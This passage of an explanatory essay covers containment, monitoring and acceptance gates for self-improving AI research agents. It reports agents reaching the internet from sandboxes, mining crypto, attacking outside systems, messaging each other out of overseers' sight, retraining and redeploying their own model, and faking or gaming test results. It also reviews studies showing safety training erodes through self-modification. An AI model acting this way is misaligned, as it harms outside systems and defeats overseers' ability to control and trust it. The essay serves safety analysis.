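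The team responded mainly by changing the training data. It went through the logs for the whole dataset, sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories and built new tasks around them. Some of these tasks include a temptation in ordinary work, such as a code-editing task in which changing protected system files looks like a quick solution. The team paired the tasks with examples of safe behaviour for later training. *Let It Flow* also describes sandboxes that each have their own network rules, but its account of the incident does not say that the team changed them in response. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* says the researchers also added tighter restrictions.

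The simple incentive doesn't explain ROME well. Mining took processors away from training, and nothing in the account suggests that it helped the agent with a task. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" implies that the behaviour served some purpose, but the team doesn't identify one.

Press accounts speculated more freely about the agent's motive. Axios wrote that it had started a "side hustle", and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* used the heading "AI wants to break free" for part of its story. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) cited "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that AIs with very different aims would all find it useful to acquire resources such as money and computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught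 repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* stayed closer to the evidence, suggesting that reinforcement learning had encouraged the agent to explore unusual sequences of actions.

Exploration could explain why the agent tried mining, but not why the behaviour recurred. Researchers could investigate this by rerunning the training from saved versions of the model and counting the mining attempts. A rising count would suggest that the training was somehow rewarding the attempts, while a steady count would suggest that the model already had the habit. The published account doesn't settle this question, or give the number of episodes or the amount of computing used for mining.

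ROME made a connection from the training servers to the outside, but the team doesn't report that the model left those servers, so "freed itself" is also too strong. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out, which AI systems have done, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

### An agent that replaced its own model

An agent can also do something nobody intended while using only the access it was given. The security company Irregular tested this in September 2026 in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. A single downloadable model ran both a coding agent and the application the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain English into a made-up query language called kelp, and at the start it got every held-out query wrong.

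The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It concluded that the model it shared with the application was the problem, trained it further and deployed the new version, which then powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

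Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. In the experiments, an updated model could also absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. Any such change affects every service that uses the model.

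Irregular argues that training and deployment can each be legitimate even when nobody has authorised the combination. It recommends controlling both whether an agent may modify a model and who approves the result. A company could withhold training tools from an agent that does routine maintenance and lose little. It can't do that with a research agent, whose job is to train models. It can let the research agent train a new model but not deploy it, and the main drawback is then the wait for approval. I know of no measurement of that delay in a working laboratory.

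### Ordinary engineering failures?

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Fortune, 2026). According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI had reduced the models' safety refusals to measure their hacking ability, and said they had become "hyperfocused" on the test.

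The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents, one of them spread over several runs, in which Claude had reached the internet and attacked real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among transcripts that the first search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* explains that Claude got online because someone had misconfigured the environment, not because it had decided to break out. Its instructions had described a simulation with no internet access. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

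Several writers conclude that "rogue" is the wrong word for such events. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that it excuses companies for behaviour they had apparently done nothing to restrict. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames weak systems engineering and asks why nobody was monitoring traffic in and out of the sandboxes.

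A good deal of evidence supports their view. AI Scientist's prompts left out the time limit, and Anthropic's test environment was connected by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the models in both companies' incidents seemed to be pursuing their assigned tests rather than goals of their own. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it recognised that the system it had reached was unrelated to the exercise.

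But agents, unlike ordinary programs, sometimes look for gaps in a badly configured sandbox. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted forbidden or out-of-scope actions in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The rates may well be lower in research that doesn't involve hacking. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, argues that traditional security is not enough because agents can improvise and use legitimate credentials. Moody also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face incident and was alarmed by how far the agents had cooperated and deceived. Compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to an AI takeover.

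It doesn't matter much for basic containment who is right, because a closed network blocks a connection whether a bug, an intruder or an agent's own plan caused it. The disagreement matters more for what a company does afterwards. If bad settings are the whole problem, the company can correct them and carry on, but if agents search for gaps, it also has to keep testing the sandbox with capable agents and prepare for gaps that the tests miss. I find the second view more convincing, mainly because a research loop gives an agent so many attempts to find one.

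### Closed networks and read-only files

The safest network setting blocks all outside connections except approved ones. A program between the sandbox and the internet checks each request against the list of approved connections. ROME's sandbox software includes such a program, which can apply different rules to each sandbox. The security site SC Media published similar advice after the ROME incident, including blocking non-standard connections unless an agent needs a known outside source.

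An agent on a closed network loses access to papers, datasets and software. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 had trained a model that would not load because a configuration file was missing. The agent downloaded the file from Hugging Face, and the model scored 28.7% on the coding test, then 37.3% after more training. On a closed network with no exception for Hugging Face, the agent might have spent its remaining hours with a model it couldn't test.

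An exception for all of Hugging Face would let in too much, though, because the site also hosts the mislabelled BFCL test questions that another agent trained on and the official models that agents were forbidden to submit. A local library of approved files would be more precise, but someone would have to choose its contents before knowing what the research would need. All PostTrainBench agents had internet access, so the results don't show how much of their performance depended on it.

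Some companies have decided to cut live web access during tests, even though this presumably makes it harder to see how their models behave on real websites. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic did this for internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions.

Read-only files protect settings that an agent needs to see but has no reason to change, such as time limits and network settings. Haldar adds that an agent should not be able to rewrite the log of its own actions. A separate system should keep that log and only add to it. Neither restriction hinders an honest agent much.

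Making the whole system read-only would hinder research much more, because installing software means writing files. The agent might be unable to try a new method because a package won't install. A temporary writable area that is deleted after each run solves much of this problem, but the software has to be reinstalled every time. How much research agents lose to failed installations is an open question.

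### Short-lived keys and spending caps

A short-lived credential expires after a set time or at the end of a job, which limits the damage if an agent keeps it or passes it on. Expiry alone might not have prevented the PostTrainBench violation, because the agent still needed the key for legitimate scoring at hour seven. The key also has to be restricted by purpose. SC Media warns that agents often inherit the broad permissions of the developer or account they run under, and recommends giving each agent its own permissions, with no power to change its billing limits.

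These restrictions can interrupt honest work. A training run may finish overnight and then fail to save its results because its key has expired. Automatic renewal helps, but the renewal system needs a way to check that a job is still running properly. Nobody seems to have measured how often expired or overly narrow keys stop useful experiments.

A spending cap works best if a program outside the agent checks it before every model call. The program keeps a running total S, calculates the most the next call could cost, m, and allows the call only if

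S + m ≤ B

where B is the budget. If several agents share the budget, the program must set aside m before each call and return whatever the call doesn't use. Otherwise, with one dollar left, 100 agents could pass the check at the same moment and each spend a dollar.

A cap on model calls doesn't limit other spending, such as processor rental. One recorded PostTrainBench run used $4.62 worth of calls to Claude, while renting the processor for ten hours costs up to about $30.

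Time limits provide the best measure of how much a budget reduces an agent's performance. The PostTrainBench scores after one and ten hours imply that, in the first hour, agents made only about a fifth to a half of their eventual improvement over the raw models' 7.5%. Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, so halving its time would have lowered its score little. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours, so a limit that barely affects one agent can substantially lower another's score.

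Budgets also go out of date quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in early July to roughly $600 by late August. A daily cap set at the early July level would have stopped the typical researcher's agents after about a quarter of their late August work. Some of that work may have been wasteful, but a spending cap doesn't separate wasteful work from useful work.

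### Compute accounting and shutdown

Compute accounting compares the processor time that machines use with the time that approved jobs should need. It could have revealed ROME's mining, because no training accounted for the processor time it used. A small unapproved training run is much harder to find in the totals. A cluster of 10,000 processors provides 240,000 processor-hours a day, and a full PostTrainBench run uses ten processor-hours, or about 0.004% of that. Catching such a run requires linking every process to an approved job and every new set of weights to an approved training run. Even then, an agent could train the wrong model inside an approved job.

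The records should come from the machines, because an agent's own account may be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had access to real tools. The failures included uncontrolled use of resources, and in several cases agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. The UK institute found that models often failed to admit cheating when asked.

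Accounting slows research if each experiment needs separate approval. Karpathy's autoresearch run averaged about one experiment every four minutes, too many for a person to record by hand. A laboratory could approve a batch with a fixed budget and let software record the individual runs. This would preserve most of the speed but make it easier for an agent to hide an unapproved run. The size of that trade-off is unknown.

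People need a way to stop an agent from outside. Closing its main program may not be enough if the agent has started other copies of itself, as AI Scientist did. A proper shutdown ends everything in the sandbox, cancels the agent's keys and cuts its network access. The shutdown controls have to be kept where the agent can't change them.

Shutdown can also be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that flags unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm can therefore lose hours of legitimate work. Saving progress regularly reduces the loss, and ROME's sandbox software can restart a run from a saved point. How often such a classifier stops legitimate research is an open question.

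Poor containment can take up far more research time than a false alarm. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved whole teams to other work during its response, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

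## How repeated self-modification wears away safety training

A research agent can stay inside its sandbox, leave the scorer alone and still end up less safe than when it started. The cause is something missing from the score. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide a self-improving agent into four parts: a model, a memory, a set of tools, and a workflow, which is the order in which the agent runs its steps. After task i, the agent changes one or more of these parts using its record of the task, τᵢ, and the feedback it got, rᵢ. The designer wants a rule for making changes that maximises

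u(τ₁, r₁) + u(τ₂, r₂) + … + u(τₙ, rₙ)

where u usually measures how well the agent performed. Refusing a dangerous request adds nothing to this total, and neither does stopping to ask permission.

A change can make an agent less cautious without lowering its score. This can easily happen by accident when the agent changes its weights, because the same weights produce both its code and its refusals, and training meant to improve the code can disturb the refusals. If caution sometimes makes the agent fail a task, the self-modification loop will even favor less cautious versions. One round may do very little damage, but the damage can accumulate because each round starts from the version the last one produced.

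### Changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues call this kind of unintended harm "misevolution", and they looked for it in each of the four parts.

Researchers tested several systems in which a model trains on tasks it sets itself. In one, Absolute-Zero, the model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. They tested versions based on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, along with AgentGen, which uses the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1. All of them gave fewer safe answers after self-training, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero on two of the smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Safety trended downward throughout the run.

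Some of the Qwen models hadn't been through the usual safety post-training, so they had less safety training to lose. Llama 3.1 is a better test because the researchers used the finished assistant. SEAgent, a system that operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks as it improves, is also a better test. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites at first, but after self-training it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

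An agent can lose caution without any change to its weights. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it learned. It then received 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes but only 54.4% with them. The share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the notes, it neither refused nor fully succeeded.

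Memory can also cause a sudden change. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B behaved steadily until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. It had just received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it concluded that refunds earn high ratings. In a related test, researchers gave seven leading models records of past successes, written to point toward the wrong action. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the records against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the models acted against those interests. The test shows that the models are vulnerable to misleading experience, but it doesn't measure how often they would come across it, because the records were made for the test.

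In the workflow experiment, the change that weakened safety was the least suspicious. A program spent 20 rounds optimising how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved coding problems. The winning workflow made three separate attempts and picked the best one. When the request was for malicious code, it tended to pick the most complete answer, which was often the most harmful. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful malicious answers rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

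When eight models built a tool for one task and reused it for another that carried a security risk, they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. There is no earlier rate to compare this with, so it is evidence of careless engineering rather than of a loss of caution over time.

### Learning from harmless tasks

A second study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), looked more closely at memory. It had seven models build up notes from harmless tasks, then tested the models on harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks on which each model acted unsafely, before and after it had access to its notes.

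| Model | Browser tasks | Other web tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
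| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Agents were less safe with the notes in all 21 comparisons. Because longer prompts can make models less reliable, the researchers also tried replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behavior on browser tasks was then 38%, close to its original 37%, compared with 51% with the notes in the same experiment. The increase therefore came from the content of the notes, which described how to get things done but never when to stop. Giving the agent more notes at once made it even less safe.

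Some of the increase comes from agents becoming more competent rather than more willing to do harm. Human reviewers examined the household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. In 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the notes had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously bungled. This may also be why the smallest model looks safest on household tasks. An incompetent agent looks safer than it is because it fails at some harmful tasks, and it looks less safe as it improves.

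When the agents kept adding to their notes as they worked, most of the damage came early and then persisted. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on the web tasks rose only from about 52% to just over 55% in more than 800 steps. It is more worrying that none of the seven models returned to its starting level in the main experiments, so there is no sign that the problem corrects itself.

### Why small losses escape notice

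Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a laboratory accepts any new version that does no more than one point worse than the last. If sₜ is the refusal rate after round t, the rule is

sₜ ≥ sₜ₋₁ − 1

A loss of one point passes in every round, and after 20 rounds the model refuses only 75%. Nobody has broken the rule. The laboratory could instead compare each version with the original:

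sₜ ≥ s₀ − 1

The first one-point loss still passes, but the second fails because it would take the model to 93%. The total loss cannot exceed one point, however many rounds there are.

The first rule is tempting because each loss looks trivial. On a test with 400 requests, a one-point loss means four more harmful answers, which could easily be chance. A twenty-point loss means 80 more, too many to be chance, but a reviewer who sees only the latest two versions never sees that total. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, calls this gradual loss "compositional drift" and considers it a more likely failure in self-modifying agents than a sudden turn to bad behavior.

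Comparing each new version with a fixed original takes little extra computing, since the laboratory has to test each version anyway. The main drawback is that the rule can block improvements. Once small losses have used up the allowance, it rejects any further change that lowers the score, even one that would make the agent much more useful. The rule can also preserve the original's mistakes. If the first version refused some harmless requests because they sounded dangerous, a test that counts those refusals as safe will block a later version that correctly answers them. It is unclear how many good changes a research loop would lose this way.

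### Repairing the damage and limiting it

A fixed comparison can reject a bad version but can't repair it. The obvious repair is to repeat the safety training after each round. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained 7-billion-parameter model a short course of safety training, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A longer course might have done more, but it would have required more computing. Each repair also has to restore as much safety as the latest round removed. If each round of self-training lowers safety by four points and each repair restores three, the model still loses 20 points in 20 rounds.

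Mixing safety examples into every round tries to prevent the loss in the first place. Training then minimises

task error + λ × safety error

where λ sets how much safety counts. If one example in ten is about safety, the same computing budget leaves a tenth less for the task itself. There is also a practical difficulty. When an agent generates its own training data, the developer has less control over what goes in, so the safety examples have to enter through a part of the system that the agent can't edit.

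A third approach limits how far the weights may move, for example by adding a penalty β‖w − w₀‖², where w is the new weights and w₀ the original. As before, the reference point matters, because if w₀ resets after every round, many small changes can add up to a large one. Even a small change may do harm, because safety training seems to be shallow. Shao and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that later training easily erodes it. The penalty also restricts useful learning, so it suits small adjustments to a finished assistant much better than post-training a raw model, which is meant to change the model substantially.

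Changing prompts takes much less effort, but it did not restore either agent's original refusal rate. Telling the coding agent that its notes were for reference only, and that it should decide for itself, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A similar reminder to the agent with the optimised workflow raised its rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

A developer can also change the score to reward caution. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it would make wider use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the cause directly. The hacking test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised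 message board. But an agent that learns to give up on apparently impossible tasks may also give up on very hard ones, which are common in research. OpenAI gives no figure for how much useful persistence this training removes.

As a last resort, the developer can return to an earlier version. This is simple for prompts and notes, which are text. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that weights are harder, because nobody can precisely reverse a single update. A laboratory that has kept a copy can restore all the old weights, but it loses everything the model has learned since.

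The return also has to cover every part that changed. Tallam gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini a new description of itself as quick and decisive, let it build up memories, then restored the original, more careful description. On a scale of decisiveness, the agent had gone from 2.0 to 7.0, and it came back only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Even after the old description was restored, the agent's memories still pushed it toward quick decisions. The 68% figure is rough because it comes from only five test tasks and one model, but the result suggests that a laboratory that restores a model's weights and leaves its notes in place may not undo much of the change.

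### The safety tax

Some of these remedies may also make a model worse at reasoning, a claimed effect of safety training known as the "safety tax". The effect is plausible because refusals are usually short, and a model trained on many short answers may learn to reason less before it replies. A clean test would compare copies of one model with and without extra safety training, on problems that give the model no reason to refuse.

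When Zhao and colleagues added records of refusals to a self-improving agent's notes, the agent became safer but completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had started refusing them. This is slightly different from losing reasoning ability. An agent that declines a task scores the same as one that tries and fails, so its benchmark score can drop sharply even if it reasons as well as ever. Better examples of when not to refuse could fix the unnecessary refusals, but they wouldn't restore lost reasoning ability.

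Comparisons between models suggest that any loss of capability from safety training is not very large. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the most capable of Zhao and colleagues' seven models, and it had by far the lowest unsafe rate on browser tasks. GPT-5 was the most resistant to the misleading records of past success. More recently, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available to the public, cheated least in Gray Swan's comparison. These results show that capable models can be safe, but they don't rule out a loss, because each model might have been more capable still with less safety training. Capability also doesn't guarantee safety, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible to the misleading records.

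I think there is considerably better evidence that safety training makes research agents refuse work than that it weakens their reasoning. If so, how much safety training hinders an agent would depend on its research. An agent that speeds up training code rarely has a reason to refuse anything, but one that builds safety tests may routinely have to write harmful requests.

### From small open models to frontier laboratories

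The experiments that changed weights used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and self-training methods that include no safety training. Frontier laboratories train much larger models, add safety training at several stages and test the result before release. I do not expect safety losses of the same size in their models.

The memory results probably carry over better, because they include models at or near the frontier in 2025. Claude's unsafe rate on browser tasks rose by six points, the smallest increase of the seven models, but that was still a relative increase of about a third, similar to GPT-4o's. Stronger safety training gave Claude a lower unsafe rate at the start but didn't stop its safety from declining. The scaffold, meaning the instructions and control code around a model, can hide or reduce such a decline. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's scaffold could reduce its models'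 tendency to attack infrastructure in the hacking test more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI has also published evidence from a later review of a frontier training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, its name for the model mainly responsible for the July break-in. During the run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, tested the limits of their tools, and sent one another unauthorized messages. OpenAI says that training then reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. This differs from the small-model experiments because the agents were cheating, but it shows that a large laboratory can also train a model for weeks without noticing that its behavior is getting worse.

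### Whether to discard a model that trained on misconduct

A laboratory that discovers something like this has to decide what to do with the model. Fixing the sandbox closes the gap the agents used, but whatever they learned remains in the weights.

Mowshowitz's *What Happened* argues that OpenAI repaired its server in early July but went on training the models that had learned to use the message board. Clark made the same criticism in August and said that the essential step would have been to go back to a version from before the misconduct and keep later data out of its training. He added that he had no inside information, and urged OpenAI to disclose what it had done.

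OpenAI's account, published on 26 August, supports much of this. An internal team saw message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the board during a test and, OpenAI says, advised that the test could continue. The company took the server offline on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July had trained while the first one was open. OpenAI locked down the model's weights by 23 July and stopped all training of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. OpenAI doesn't say how much training took place between 5 and 25 July, and it doesn't mention returning to an earlier version after the first discovery.

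In OpenAI's defense, the leaders handling the July outage apparently did not understand what the message board meant. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that this makes the earlier sightings more troubling, since people had seen the problem and had not reported it to their superiors. I think this was the more basic failure, because a company can't decide whether to discard a model if the people responsible don't know they have that decision to make.

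By the end of July, OpenAI had gone further than returning Internal Model 1 to an earlier version. It had moved the weights to restricted storage and begun re-encrypting them. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reports that OpenAI had mothballed the model, which it never meant to release. That made the model relatively easy to give up. Astra, OpenAI's next product, posed a harder question. A research model from the same family as Astra had broken into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI says this model had different post-training from the version intended for release, but it did not say in its August post whether it had returned the release version to an earlier state.

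OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure.

How much training is lost by returning to an earlier copy of a model depends heavily on how soon someone notices the misconduct. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message on 12 May, a team saw such activity around 26 May, and training of the model stopped on 25 July. For a run that spanned the whole period, returning to the 12 May copy would have meant losing two weeks of training in late May, but more than ten weeks by 25 July. A laboratory that often saves copies and checks them for misconduct may never have to choose between safety and keeping months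 of work.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a compromised model. Most of what it learned may be harmless, and further safety training might remove the rest. If the laboratory starts again with the same tasks and sandbox, the new model could also learn the same habits. But the short course of safety training that Shao and colleagues tried recovered little, and a model can pass its developer's tests while keeping habits that nobody tested for. I would want a laboratory to go back whenever training has rewarded serious misconduct, unless it has strong evidence that it has removed the habit. A few attempts at misconduct that earned no reward seem a much weaker reason to discard months of work.

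In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, shortly before its planned October release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks without help, but less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission. OpenAI has not linked these faults to the training behind the July incident. OpenAI found them in testing because the model was clearly worse than the one before it. It might not have noticed a smaller decline repeated over several releases.

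## Tests a change must pass before it is adopted

OpenAI finishes few enough models that people can examine each one before release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But an agent that edits its own scaffold can propose dozens of changes in a week, so designers often let a program called an acceptance gate decide whether to adopt each one. The gate compares the changed version with the incumbent, the version currently in use, and adopts or discards the change. It can err by adopting a bad change (a false acceptance) or discarding a good one (a false rejection).

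Some self-improving agents can adopt changes without passing a test first. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) lists five earlier systems in which agents wrote lasting notes for themselves and kept them without measuring whether the notes broke anything that used to work. Zhao and colleagues found that notes of this kind made all seven of the models they tested less safe.

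### What the agent may edit

The basic design rule is that an agent may edit whatever helps it work, but nothing that determines its grade. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that follows this rule. Ganesan, an independent researcher, ran it on fourteen problems over six days in October for about $180 in model use. It improved on the best published results for four open problems in quantum information. The agent runs on Claude models and can change its scaffold but not the models' weights.

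The software has two parts. The "genome" contains the agent's prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of advice from earlier work, and its procedure for proposing changes to itself. The "kernel" contains the scorers, the hidden test data, the version history, the budget and the gate. Agents work in sandboxes that include the genome but none of the kernel, so they can't open the hidden tests or rewrite the scorers. The kernel grades their work in a separate sandbox and keeps its own log of what they ran.

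The separate log matters because an agent's own record may be false. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an early self-improving coding agent that raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of rewriting its own code. When the model behind it had a very long text to read, it sometimes made up a test run. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. A gate that relied on the agent's record would have counted them. The researchers later used the system to reduce these fabrications, and found that it gamed the score more often if they let it see the checking code.

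*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes that agents keep the tests they write for debugging, while a hidden audit compares the new version with the current one, so that an agent can't approve a change with its own tests alone.

Locking the scorer can also block legitimate repairs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own scaffold. One of its scoring scripts crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent patched its own code to prevent the crash. The patch was helpful, but an agent that can repair its scorer can also corrupt it. Under a strict lock, AIDE² would have had to report the fault and wait for someone to fix it.

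### A written rule and an enforced one

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) shows that a written rule may achieve little. Meiklejohn had an autonomous program develop software to recognise which song the band Goose was playing at a live show. The instructions said to keep training and test data separate, and the program's report showed a clean split. But the program had paired the recordings and divided the pairs at random, so the same recording could appear in one pair in training and in another in the test. The software could therefore score well by recognising a performance it had already encountered. Correcting the split lowered the score.

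Meiklejohn then started again with stricter written rules, which reserved 25 recordings for one final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from reading them.

Neither failure required intent to cheat, since the program could satisfy the wording of the first rule and still defeat its purpose. Software would enforce these rules by rejecting any split that puts recordings of the same performance on both sides, and by keeping the reserved files locked until someone logged their release. A program that wasn't cheating would lose little except the use of the reserved recordings during development.

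### One change through the gate

In the Infinity Machine, a "meta agent" based on Claude Opus 5.5 begins a change to the genome by reading the records of recent runs, looking for a weakness and proposing one limited edit. It includes its evidence and predicts which results will improve. If its predictions keep failing, the system uses the agent less often.

The kernel first checks the files. The edit may change at most 12, all of them in the genome, and every kernel file must be identical to the original down to the byte. The kernel then runs the new version on three visible tasks, such as writing a program to read a common data format, and on two held-out ones. If v is the score on the visible tasks, h the score on the held-out tasks and c the cost, the new version must satisfy

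v(new) ≥ v(old) − 0.03

h(new) ≥ h(old) − 0.03

c(new) ≤ 1.5 × c(old)

Scores run from 0 to 1. The 0.03 allowance accounts for chance variation. Finally, if the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel holds the change until a person has reviewed it.

Here are three invented candidates, each of which changes only a few permitted files:

| Version | Visible tasks | Held-out tasks | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
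| Incumbent | 0.60 | 0.58 | $3.00 | |
| A: advice to try ideas on a small case first | 0.66 | 0.57 | $3.60 | Accept |
| B: solve each task three times and submit the best answer | 0.72 | 0.69 | $8.70 | Reject |
| C: a new search tool | 0.95 | 0.91 | $2.40 | Park |

Candidate A passes because its small loss on the held-out tasks is within the allowance. B scores better than A on both sets but costs 2.9 times as much as the incumbent. C scores best and costs the least of the three. It may be a real breakthrough, or the new tool may be exploiting a flaw in the scorer. A person has to check which, because either could produce the same score.

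This gate compares each version only with the previous one, so it lets small losses add up. Five accepted changes that each raise the cost by 50% would make the agent 7.6 times as expensive. The gate's test tasks are all programming exercises, so a change that made the agent less cautious would pass unless the designer added safety tests.

So far the gate has been used on only one real change. After 16 runs, the system wrote four pieces of advice for its playbook, such as not repeating searches recorded in earlier notes. It scored 0.944 on the visible tasks with this advice and 0.927 without it, and 1.000 on the held-out tasks either way. The cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, a factor of 2.02, so the gate rejected the playbook.

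This was probably a reasonable decision, since Ganesan ran each task only once and says the gain of 0.017 is within the noise. But the tasks were a poor test of the advice, which made the agent run more experiments. Extra experiments might be worthwhile on a hard research problem, but the incumbent could already do these tasks, so there was almost nothing to gain. The starting scores were also so high that no change could have gained more than 0.073, so the rule for suspiciously large gains could never have applied.

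### Public and private scores

The Infinity Machine works on research problems in a separate loop, where agents try to raise a public score. If a problem has hidden data, the kernel also calculates a private score that no agent sees, and Ganesan reports this score. In a chip-design task, for example, the best design used 128.8 units of energy per operation on the public workload and 130.1 on the private one, so the agent had not merely fitted its design to the public workload.

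Ganesan took this idea from AIDE², in which the agent tries to raise a public score on each task but the gate selects new versions of the agent by their private scores. In an eight-day run, the gate accepted seven of 99 proposed changes, and the average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a version that people had developed over two years. The rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks also fell, from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes caused the fall, so the result is only weak evidence that selecting by private scores produces more honest agents.

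Even with private scores, the Infinity Machine's agents gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round. In one task, agents had to build the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers, with size measured by the number of adjustable parameters. One agent had already built a valid network with five. Another then claimed to need only one, but it had written the other four into the program as fixed constants. In a task about quantum codes, the formula for partial credit gave 0.81 to a large code that did not work and 0.80 to a smaller one that did.

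The other two cases came from a search for planets, which looked for the dip in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it. Agents reported dips of 500% to 1,200%, which are impossible because a star can't lose more than 100% of its light. After Ganesan tightened the rules, an agent noticed that credit for rare kinds of dip had no upper limit, and submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs.

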